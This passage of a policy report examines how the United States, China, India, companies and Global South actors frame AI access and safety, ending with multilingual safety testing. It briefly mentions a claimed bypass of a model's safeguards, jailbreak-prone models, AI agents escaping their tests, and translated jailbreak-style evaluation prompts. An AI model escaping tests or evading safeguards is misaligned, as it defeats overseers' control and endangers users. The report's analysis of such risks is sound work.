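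The export policy is consistent with the opposition to global rules. If governments agreed to ban the release of any model that fails a test for helping to make biological weapons, most of the companies that would have to run the test or delay a launch would be American, and the United States would have to let foreigners check the results. The same rule would require almost nothing of Kenya or Nepal. A promise to widen access requires no change at an American laboratory, and the United States can count ordinary sales as progress towards it. Some forms of access would be expensive, such as compulsory technology transfer or fixed contributions to a global fund, but the United States has not endorsed any text that requires them.

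In September 2026, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that warnings about AI were overblown, which was consistent with this policy. Yet his government had acted on such a warning three months earlier. On 12 June, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls would apply to its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls covered every country outside the United States and every foreigner inside it. An official said that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 altogether.

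Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days early but ruled out compulsory licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that decision makers evidently no longer cared about the strategy behind the export programme. The episode showed foreign ministries that they could build services on an American model and lose them within a day because of a danger that Washington alone had assessed.

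Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compares the embargo with the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. He counts some 46 governments funding about 135 "sovereign AI" projects. He was writing less than three weeks after the order, so most of these projects must predate it, and the order strengthened a movement already under way.

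Lutnick's answer, presented at the G7 summit in France that month, was to give "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, warned that access would then become a privilege. The Next Web (2026) complained that the G7 had not consulted the Global South about the scheme. France had invited Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya to join the summit's discussions, but nothing suggests that they helped design it.

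Pax Silica, the other American programme, deals mainly with supply chains. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the flow of chips, AI equipment and rare earths among friendly countries. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Argentina, Chile, El Salvador and Panama. Its first funding call offers three agreements of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. At the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several experts asked what the initiative had to offer and said that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

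### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China made wider access part of its AI diplomacy before the United States did. Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and China later sponsored the UN resolution on capacity-building. In July 2025, days after the American plan came out, China published its own action plan, which favoured open-source models and gave international institutions a leading role. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that, according to officials, it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and any willing government could join. That autumn Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that Trump skipped.

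Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. WAICO is based in Shanghai and is not part of the UN, although Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

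In his keynote speech at the opening ceremony, Chinese President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South (Xi, 2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, which would average about eight places a year for each country. China would also set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries the use of MAZU, a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather. Xi named no budget and offered no computing power. At the same ceremony, the Cambodian prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global (2026).

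The more valuable Chinese offer comes from companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others publish the weights of capable models, so a university in Jakarta can download one, adapt it to Indonesian and keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides later. The June order could not have cut off such a user. Misuse is also harder to stop because the companies cannot recall the weights. Running a large model still takes chips and steady electricity, so Indonesia or Brazil will gain more than a low-income country. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' account thought China had done more to build capacity through these releases than through diplomacy.

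China may not keep offering free models. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak-based institute on Asia, the economist Alicia García Herrero explains that a company cannot charge much for a model that anyone can download. Fierce competition has squeezed margins further, and Chinese AI firms have made almost no visible profit despite their breakthroughs. Some Chinese developers now release models in stages or keep part of their work closed. Neither WAICO nor the Chinese government has promised to keep the models free.

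In return, China gets a larger market for its technology, support for its positions at the UN, and allies against American chip controls. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, by which he meant those controls. Similarly, an Iranian diplomat at WAICO's first summit in Beijing called for affordable access to models and computing power for all countries and warned that technological restrictions widen the gap between them, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, sees a further aim. He thinks WAICO will make state control of information look normal, as China trains officials and sets standards through it.

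Waico's founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries besides China. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU signed. India did not join either. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam joined on 31 July, and the number of signatories had reached 38 by November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. Some participants in the Brookings meeting described African membership as thin. The ten African founders are a small share of the continent's 54 countries, though they made up more than a third of the founding members.

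Countries can join WAICO without choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and its president offered to host WAICO's Central Asia office. Members mostly give general reasons for joining. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining reflected its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO mostly groups together projects that China was already running with individual countries, but that China may still look like the steadier partner after the American restrictions.

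In the speech in which he promised training and weather warnings, Xi also called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for better measures to prevent loss of control. This is stronger language on control than anything in the New Delhi declaration, but it came without an international obligation for Chinese companies. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", meaning to get around their safeguards through prompting, than comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing. For now, China's statements on safety commit it to as little as US statements on access commit the United States, because each government still decides what its own companies must do.

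### India as spokesman and contender

India buys most of its advanced chips and cloud services from American companies and wants to become an AI power itself. At the Paris summit, which he co-chaired, Narendra Modi said that countries had to ensure equitable access to AI, particularly for the Global South. His government then presented its own summit as a chance to give the South a voice. Before that summit, IDSA had more candidly recommended that India seek outcomes in line with its strategic interests.

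India offers other developing countries a "third way" between the American and Chinese approaches. Its model is digital public infrastructure, the state-backed identity (Aadhaar) and payment (UPI) systems that hundreds of millions of Indians use. A government following this approach adds AI to public services in local languages, on top of systems that already work, instead of trying to build a frontier model. Brookings, which considers complete self-sufficiency in AI unattainable for most countries, praised the Indian strategy as pragmatic.

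The summit raised India's standing, attracted investors and got the United States and China to sign the same declaration. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by a researcher at the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, notes that the declaration does not mention the UN Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, which was less than five months away. The United States opposed the panel that same month, so the omission may have helped secure its signature. India also had little reason to promote a rival forum.

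Other countries have reasons to doubt the third way. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute and two partner organisations, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) point out that Google Pay and PhonePe, owned by the American retailer Walmart, dominate India's open payments system. They add that automated welfare decisions have shut people out of benefits, with little accountability. India also sells software platforms to other developing countries, so it has its own interests as a supplier. Rwanda and Nigeria are competing with it for investors by presenting themselves as places to scale up AI products. India's claim to stand apart from both powers became harder to maintain when it joined Pax Silica during its own summit.

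### Companies and the New Delhi pledges

Reports of the investment that companies promised around the New Delhi summit range from $200 billion to over $250 billion. In the opening days, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the lower figure as the amount India hoped to attract over two years. By the end, he counted more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, mainly for data centres and the power to run them. DFRLab repeats the higher total and says it covers infrastructure and partnerships.

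| Company | Pledge | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (India) | about $110 billion | seven years |
| Adani (India) | $100 billion | by 2035 |
| Amazon | $35 billion | by 2030 |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | four years |
| Google | $15 billion | five years |

These five pledges add up to about $278 billion, enough to account for the official total on their own. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* gives the figures for the three American companies, which announced their pledges before the summit began. Amazon's pledge covers its whole business in India, not just AI. Because the pledges run for periods as different as four and nine years, their sum gives little idea of annual spending, and companies can cancel plans if demand is weak. All the money is also for India, and a data centre like the one Google is building in Visakhapatnam won't help a clinic in Malawi unless somebody pays for the clinic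 to use it.

Companies want users as well as sites, and India has a very large online population, most of whom do not yet pay for AI. OpenAI has a programme for Indian teachers, while Anthropic has focused on farming, education and Indian languages. Google also uses India to test and improve its models, according to Deshmukh and colleagues. Better language data therefore helps Hindi speakers and improves the company's product.

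Executives have also gained official roles in the campaign for access. In July 2026 the ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include the heads of Nvidia and Amazon and senior figures from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, alongside presidents and UN officials. Its stated priority is people who are still offline. The companies cannot sell to people who are offline, so their commercial interest matches the public interest here. The two are less likely to match when a government chooses between buying American cloud services and paying for a shared public alternative.

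### Whether "impact" and "democratisation" serve industry

Deshmukh and colleagues accuse the summit's organisers and the industry of using the language of development to extend the power of large companies. They argue that "democratisation" could mean breaking up the concentration of computing power and data in a few firms, or it could mean giving everybody a chatbot, which would leave that concentration in place and bring the firms more customers. They expected the second meaning to prevail because it suits both the companies and the governments trying to attract them. Local start-ups would then build on foreign models and clouds and remain dependent on their owners, as "barnacles on the hull" of the large companies.

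They wrote this a month before the summit, and the declaration partly supports their view, since governments recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and India had renamed the pillar on inclusion as one on access. Amnesty International criticised mass surveillance in India and called the summit largely irrelevant to binding protection of rights. DFRLab welcomed the attention to health and farming but found that civil society and workers' organisations lacked strong representation.

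Deshmukh and colleagues also object to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, where governments concentrated on future dangers from the most advanced systems and relied on companies' voluntary promises. In their view, the focus on access and the focus on future dangers both let the industry avoid enforceable rules on labour, competition and children's safety, so their complaint is not that access has pushed out existential risk. Someone who wants binding limits on frontier models could agree with much of this, but would want the first rules to cover different harms.

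The main reply is that governments in the Global South asked for investment. In Shanghai, Cambodia's prime minister requested models and computing power, and governments put capacity-building first in the UN's consultation. Rwanda and Nigeria were competing for AI projects without any instruction from Silicon Valley. Deshmukh and colleagues concede that many developing countries fear being left further behind if they do not adopt AI. DFRLab reads the New Delhi pledges as a sign that countries of the South are becoming builders and regulators of AI. That reading is too generous, because the money is going to India and much of it will fund assets that foreign companies will own.

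A government can want investment and still get a poor deal, so the reply is stronger against the charge about motives than the charge about terms. The terms that matter are who owns the data centre, what tax and electricity price it pays, whether local researchers can afford to use it, and who keeps the rights to recordings of local speech. The headline pledges include almost none of these details. The accusation of capture will look exaggerated if local firms get computing power at a fair price and can switch suppliers, but Deshmukh and colleagues will have been right if the main result is subsidised land and power for servers used by customers elsewhere.

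### How much these interests explain

Developing countries had been demanding wider access since the UN's digital divide meetings of 2003 and 2005, so the interests of the large powers and companies do not explain where the demand came from. It appeared in the Bletchley Declaration, although safety was the host's main concern, and in the American resolution of March 2024, under the Biden administration. Because countries have equal votes at the UN, the demand would probably have stayed on the agenda there whatever Washington wanted.

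The interests of these governments and companies help explain why safety received less attention in the summit texts. The US government that took office in January 2025 opposed international rules on AI, and each summit host wanted to attract investment. IDSA puts the investment announced around the Paris summit at $300 billion, and Deshmukh and colleagues recall that news coverage of Emmanuel Macron promoting French AI companies outlasted coverage of the summit's official theme. Frontier risk had nearly vanished from the Paris statement before the United States refused to sign it, so American opposition cannot be the whole cause. Hosts seeking investment also had their own reasons to leave out alarming subjects.

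The backers' interests also explain why their promises of access are so weak. The United States offers products for sale, China offers training places and models that its companies may stop giving away, and India offers a template. None of them has accepted a duty to pay for another country's access. If developing countries had relied on UN votes alone, they might have won an agreement that gave them a stronger claim to money on paper, but the United States would probably not have signed it.

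These interests do not fully explain the agenda. Hardly any of them changed between July and September 2026, yet catastrophic risk returned to the centre of UN debate after AI agents escaped their tests. Commercial interests also do not always lead companies to play down danger. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies were opening offices in India in February, urged the Security Council in September to cooperate on the risks of the systems their companies sell.

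## How governments and researchers in the Global South define AI safety

The United States, China and India all offer AI on the assumption that developing countries want the technology soon and worry less about its dangers. Ministers from developing countries often talk that way, and their governments put capacity-building first in the UN's consultation. Yet their written strategies contain more about risk than their speeches suggest. Researchers and campaigners from the same countries also disagree with their governments, and with one another, about what safety should mean.

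Many governments want to build an AI economy before anyone restricts the technology. A group of mostly African researchers wants safety work to cover both local harms and very large-scale risks. Campaigners see the concentration of AI in a few companies and states as the main danger. These groups overlap. For example, Rachel Adams, of the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, contributed to the African Union's AI strategy and co-wrote the researchers' plan for African AI safety.

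### Development before restriction

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which ministers adopted in Accra that July, is the fullest official statement of the first view. Only one of its five focus areas concerns risk. The other four are about building infrastructure and skills, attracting investment, cooperating within Africa and beyond, and using AI in fields such as farming and health.

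The African Union's list of risks includes bias, lost jobs, breaches of privacy, electronic waste, manipulated elections and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. It also includes the AI divide, because unequal access could deepen existing inequalities and hold back Africa's competitiveness. By this list, a government that builds a data centre reduces one risk but may add to another on the list by using scarce water.

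In its section on safety, the African Union describes safe and secure AI more narrowly, mainly as AI that keeps out intruders and does not leak data. It takes its examples of threats from an annex to the discussion paper that Britain published before the Bletchley summit: cyberattacks and fraud, fake media that erode trust in government, and failures in physical systems such as critical infrastructure. Britain's main paper also covered loss of control, which the African Union left out of its examples.

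The African Union's AI strategy does not use "existential" or "catastrophic" in its list of risks or its section on safety. The African Union does warn that military AI could wrongly predict an attack and lead rival states to escalate, which would be a large-scale danger. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes the African Union's AI documents as ranging from youth innovation to "existential threats". The African Union's proposals include an annual conference on AI safety and security and a centre of excellence to study the risks. Okolo and Raji call the strategy non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding agreement later.

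Safety has an even smaller place in the declaration that African governments signed in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025, at the first Global AI Summit on Africa. The text, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), acknowledges the outcomes of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The word "safe" appears once, to describe the African AI economy that a new fund would create, and "catastrophic", "existential" and "frontier" never appear. The governments did endorse safeguards for privacy and human dignity, and an African scientific panel to study the risks and opportunities of AI.

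The declaration is most specific about building AI capacity. Governments promised computing infrastructure for every region of the continent, open African datasets, preference for African suppliers and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The fund would be 20 times the size of the global fund Guterres has proposed. The declaration says the money would come from public, private and philanthropic sources but does not name any contributors. CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start* called the text bold and comprehensive but "very, very fluffy in parts".

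The signatories were 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments on digital policy. CIL (2025), a law centre at the National University of Singapore, also counts 54 signatories. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was fighting Rwandan-backed rebels at the time, is not on the list. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025) reports that the Kenyan company Qhala, Smart Africa and a Rwandan technology centre coordinated the work, with support from the Gates Foundation for the launch. The involvement of a technology company makes the text's industry focus less surprising.

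BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted rules that would reduce risks and meet the needs of all countries, with the UN at the centre and each state keeping the right to regulate under its own laws. They also asked for access to the technology, help with capacity-building and protection against excessive data collection. The statement only partly represents the Global South, since Russia and China belong to BRICS and both have strategic reasons to prefer the UN to Western-led groups.

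Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi addressed the fear of superhuman machines more directly at the Paris summit in February 2025. He acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and answered that only humans hold the key to their shared future. He called job losses the most feared disruption from AI and said that past technologies had changed work rather than ended it. He also asked for common standards that address risks and build trust. He raised the long-term danger to reassure his audience and proposed nothing to deal with it.

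According to The Straits Times, Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize said at the UN in September 2026 that poorly governed AI could deepen inequality, expose critical systems and displace workers. His concerns show how a small country can worry about serious harm without thinking of AI escaping human control.

Expected economic gains are the main reason for putting development first. The World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could let developing countries achieve a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, internet connections and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimated a month earlier that, under the right conditions, AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. That would be about 0.4% a year, a useful gain but far less than a century's worth of development. Both estimates depend on conditions within each country,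 and those the World Bank names do not require more powerful models than today's.

Southern governments do accept some restrictions on AI. Okolo and Raji describe a Kenyan bill that would require licences for AI and robotics, and a Mexican bill that would require companies to get approval before deploying an AI system. Brazil's proposed law would class some systems as posing excessive risk and introduce penalties. All three were still drafts when Okolo and Raji wrote in 2025. Most of the rules would apply to people who use or sell AI in these countries, since hardly any companies there train frontier models.

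### Local harms and large-scale risks together

Rachel Adams and more than 20 other African researchers and practitioners object that governments have done little about safety to match these plans for adoption. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) point out that safety work has to happen alongside adoption because governments and donors want AI to speed up development. They also fear that if powerful states concentrate on technical safety, nobody will deal with the social and economic harms that affect Africa most.

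Segun and colleagues apply the categories of the first *International AI Safety Report* (malicious use, malfunction, and wider harms to society) to African cases. Altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to produce comments and articles around Ghana's presidential election. Ugandan police said facial-recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared the government would use the cameras against its opponents.

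Their evidence on government action comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries that Adams's centre produces. Africa had the lowest average score of any region on safety, accuracy and reliability. Researchers found some activity in 11 of 41 African countries (26.8%), and only Kenya had government activity in both policy and practice as well as activity by outside groups. The data end in November 2023, so they exclude the African Union's strategy and other later developments. The index is based on evidence of activity, and a single policy paper may count, so it probably overstates how much some of the 11 countries are doing.

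They propose a five-point plan:

- Laws based on human rights, with a say for the people whom an AI system affects and ways to hold its owners to account.
- An African AI safety institute that tests local models, studies risks on the continent and obtains enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
- Public education about AI, from school lessons to campaigns that help people recognise false content.
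- An early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests of its accuracy in more than 25 African languages.
- A yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years, which would report on incidents and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members.

Some of the five points build on existing work. The African Union had already promised the yearly conference, and Kenya belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, although it had no institute of its own. Most African states also have data protection and cybercrime laws that they could extend to AI. None of the five points has a budget, and a single institute would need years of steady income before it could test frontier models.

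The early-warning system could also be dangerous, because a government could use it to find its critics. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory stories and alert journalists, community groups and the authorities. Segun and colleagues themselves write that many African leaders do not have a record of tolerating opposition. The legal protections in the first point would therefore have to be working before anyone switched on the early-warning system in the fourth.

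The plan claims to cover large-scale risks, but it treats them less convincingly than local harms. The paper's heading on military risks includes "loss of control", but the text below it concerns armed groups seizing AI-enabled weapons, private military companies using AI without oversight, and terrorists making propaganda. It does not discuss AI systems that evade their operators. This may be a reasonable choice for researchers who know the Sahel better than Silicon Valley laboratories. The paper argues strongly for adding local harms to the safety agenda but gives little guidance on the largest harms.

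Okolo and Raji argue that the countries with the AI industry also write its rules, which leads them to make a similar demand for African institutions. In their view, giving other governments a peripheral role in a meeting, or asking them to sign a finished text, doesn't change this. Global Majority countries would have to help start the negotiations.

One of their examples complicates this argument. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject. Yet no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025, perhaps because the convention follows European legal traditions or because ratifying treaties takes time.

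Okolo and Raji recommend training for officials, regional centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, and rotating leadership for international talks, as in the G7 and G20. They also suggest "AI development bonds", which a specialised body would issue to pay for research. Investors would expect repayment, so the bonds would suit a country with good credit better than one already in debt trouble. Their chapter supports the researchers' case for participation, but it contains almost nothing on catastrophic risk and does not help governments decide which dangers to discuss in the talks.

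In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) go further on catastrophic risk. They admit that while Southeast Asian policymakers struggle to keep up with foreign technology, "we've barely moved the needle" on catastrophic and existential risk. They want the UN Global Dialogue to have a permanent group on these risks, with balanced regional membership and the power to commission independent technical assessments. Governments and researchers of the Global Majority would then help define the risks instead of inheriting definitions from the companies that build the models.

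Their remark about the region is an impression rather than a measurement, but the official documents fit it. Okolo and Raji describe the 2024 AI governance guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which sorts AI systems by how much human oversight they need. Systems with minimal risk can run with very little supervision, while people must keep control of high-risk systems at all times. The guide includes case studies and templates that companies can adapt, which is practical help for a bank or hospital introducing AI. It assumes that people can take back control when they want to.

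### Control over AI as the main danger

Campaign groups object to a different assumption, that the present AI industry is a sound basis for development if governments manage its side effects. In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), published three days before the Geneva Dialogue, two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, say that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The networks share Png's complaint about the use of cheap labour and minerals from the South, and extend it to land, water and energy. They argue that the "emerging AI order lacks legitimacy" and that the many summits have failed to deal with the central problem.

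The two networks want governments to end what they call AI extractivism, hold companies accountable throughout the supply chain, govern data more fairly between countries, and invest in publicly owned computing power. They also ask for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate treaties under which all states share the duty to deal with a problem, but those that did most to cause it and have the most money must do more.

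This definition of safety is unusually broad, and it may not be about safety at all. Poor pay for data workers is an injustice whether or not the resulting model is dangerous, and a publicly owned model could still help somebody make a weapon. The campaigners' argument about who makes decisions is stronger, because a few executives can choose to release a risky system while the people in other countries who would bear the consequences have no way to object.

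*The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty*, by the South African organisation Research ICT Africa, takes a similar view of the New Delhi summit. It welcomes the broad participation but calls the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". New Delhi led to no new alliance of middle powers, whereas Paris had produced a coalition on AI's environmental effects and Seoul had expanded the safety institutes. Research ICT Africa also says the signatories committed to adopting frameworks for sovereign AI, which is hard to reconcile with the text they signed, since it describes its initiatives as voluntary.

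Research ICT Africa argues that global safety discussions often concentrate on frontier risks and ignore targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. It wants developers to be accountable for a system from design until after release. One of its researchers, Scott Timcke, is also an author of the African safety agenda, which tries to bring both sets of risks together. The difference is partly one of emphasis, but an organisation that thinks frontier risk already gets too much attention is unlikely to ask for a permanent UN group on the subject.

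The Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2026) is a network with member organisations and associates in more than 60 countries. At the Geneva Dialogue, its programme director, Raman Jit Singh Chima, told governments that "the development of AI is not inevitable". He was uneasy that they were under pressure to jump ahead to AI before they had finished working out how to govern the internet. If the pace of AI development is a choice, poor countries don't have to accept the argument that they must adopt AI now or fall behind for good.

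Some governments share part of this complaint. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be mere users of technology or "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they did little to shape. A ministry helps make the rules only if it can influence the tests a model must pass, the conditions of its sale or the decision to release it. Wagner argued for fairness between states and did not ask for workers or citizens to have more power against their own governments.

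### What surveys show

Surveys can partly show whether ministers, researchers and campaigners share the worries of people at home. Four large ones cover developing countries. Gallup conducted the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll in 2019. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran a survey around the end of 2024, as did a team from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, and the Pew Research Center followed in early 2025.

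| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll | about 150,000 people in 142 countries | 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean expected AI mostly to do harm, compared with 11% in East Asia |
| UNDP | about 21,000 people in 21 countries | In countries with low or medium human development, about two-thirds expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year |
| Melbourne and KPMG | about 48,000 people in 47 countries | 57% in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies |
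| Pew | about 28,000 people in 25 countries | 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans |

The higher trust in emerging economies fits the ministers' optimism, but the Melbourne survey used online panels. In India or Nigeria, such panels mostly reach younger, better-educated people in cities, who have the most to gain from AI and already use it. Pew, by contrast, found that most Indians and Kenyans had heard little or nothing about AI, and their views could change quickly as they learn more.

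Public opinion also differs too much between regions for there to be a single Southern view. About half of Brazilians told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, roughly the same share as in the United States, while Indians were far less worried. The pessimism in Latin America goes back at least to the 2019 poll, well before ChatGPT. Pew also found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, which helps a government that prefers national rules to international ones.

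In none of these surveys did respondents rank the risk of human extinction against a lack of access to AI, so the results cannot show that citizens of poor countries care less about existential risk. They do show that many people expect benefits from AI, and that government optimism about it has more public support in India than in Brazil.

### How each view would judge a slowdown

A negotiated slowdown would be an agreement, most likely between the United States and China, to train more powerful models more slowly or only after they pass agreed tests. It is a useful case because its costs and benefits would be very different for countries that build frontier models and countries that don't. The African Union, Kigali and BRICS texts date from 2024 and 2025, before governments gave the idea much attention, so the likely positions of the governments behind them have to be inferred.

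Governments that put development first would probably be suspicious of a slowdown in frontier AI. They might fear that it would delay cheaper and better models, including the open-weight ones that their universities can download. Yet little in the Kigali plan depends on progress at the frontier. Data centres, training and datasets in African languages would be useful with existing models, and a slowdown would give poor countries some time to develop them.

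The stronger objection is that limits on AI training could keep other countries from catching up later. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which it considers discriminatory because five states may keep nuclear weapons that the others may not acquire. A limit on AI training that began after American and Chinese companies had built the leading models would invite the same complaint. India would probably ask for a limit high enough to leave room for its own companies, or for guaranteed access to the most advanced models in exchange for restraint.

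Among those who want local and large-scale risks handled together, Bąk and colleagues come closest to stating a view on a slowdown. They want the UN Dialogue to help define which AI capabilities need "collective oversight, restraint and coordination". They thus accept that some capabilities should be held back, provided that more than a few countries decide which, but they do not call for a general slowdown. Segun and colleagues take no position. A slowdown would give their proposed institute time to hire staff and obtain computing power before more dangerous models appeared. But it would do nothing about election deepfakes or voice-cloning scams, which criminals can produce with existing tools, so they would probably oppose any deal that diverted attention and money from those problems.

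APC's claim that AI's development is not inevitable fits well with slowing it down, but APC did not propose a slowdown in Geneva. Campaigners who want to limit corporate power would presumably welcome proof that governments can restrain the largest companies. They would also have reason to distrust an agreement that two governments wrote with those companies' help. If nobody could train a larger model, the firms already ahead would keep their customers and face less competition.

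Common but differentiated responsibilities would settle who has to slow down first, but would make an agreement harder to reach. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only industrialised countries had emissions targets. The United States never ratified it, partly because China and India had none. Differentiation is also harder for AI because emissions from a small poor country barely affect the climate, whereas one dangerous model could do great harm wherever it was trained. A workable deal might therefore have to apply the same safety limit everywhere and vary only who pays for testing and who receives help.

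### What divides these countries

The countries that most often speak for the Global South are not typical of it. India aims to develop frontier AI, subsidises computing for its companies and has its own platforms to sell. The United Arab Emirates has gone further in spending to become a leading AI country. Abu Dhabi's AI company G42 is developing a campus there with American partners, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirates will also host the 2028 AI summit and choose its subject.

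Segun and colleagues list the partnership between Microsoft and G42 among the sources of African dependence, alongside Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba. Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024. Kenyan officials negotiating over price, data and the right to withdraw would face a foreign supplier much like any other, even if the programme looks from Abu Dhabi like cooperation between developing regions.

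The least developed countries are not building frontier AI, so a slowdown would do them little direct harm. They would gain more from cheap internet connections, grants and help after cyberattacks than from subsidised chips. Pacific island states are in a similar position. Okolo and Raji report that these governments have concentrated on general digital services, and that Fiji plans a national AI framework by 2027. They recommend pooling the work across the region. Small states influence AI governance mainly through joint negotiation and votes at the UN, while India and the United Arab Emirates can also bargain directly with the US government or with a company.

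Some of the sharpest disagreements are within countries. A campaigner in Kampala and the Ugandan police both care about security, but the campaigner's main worry may be the police cameras. African governments can jointly demand sovereignty over data and computing power without agreeing on what citizens may demand of their own state. The Kigali text left most of that question to national law.

The question of who pays would probably expose divisions within the Global South fastest. If a treaty required rich countries to fund AI capacity elsewhere and defined "rich" by average income, the Emirates would be a donor and China might still claim help as a developing country. If the treaty used computing power instead, China would owe more than any country except the United States, and India might eventually have to contribute. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance name American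 and Chinese corporations together as the dominant powers, which points towards using computing power. China belongs to the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, so a proposal based on computing power would divide that coalition before the United States objected.

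## Arguments for treating access as part of AI safety

Rich countries would have to pay for most of any programme to widen access to AI, and so far they have promised little. Fairness is one reason for them to pay, and self-interest is another, because wider access might also make AI safer for them. There are four main arguments that it would, and some are stronger than others.

### Safety tests leave people out

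One argument starts from how developers test models. It has three premises:

- Developers and researchers test safeguards mainly in English and a few other languages.
- Safeguards that work in English often work less well in other languages.
- A country without its own evaluators will struggle to notice such failures or get developers to correct them.

If all three are true, people in these countries are less safe, and helping them test models is safety work as well as development aid.

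Good evidence supports the premise about English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (collections of prompts used to train or test safeguards) were entirely in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review that found a growing language gap in safety research across nearly 300 publications.

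*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in early 2025 in which government institutes compared safeguards across languages. Singapore led the work, with partners from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They translated 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get round a model's safeguards into nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether the answers were acceptable, and people who knew each language also reviewed them.

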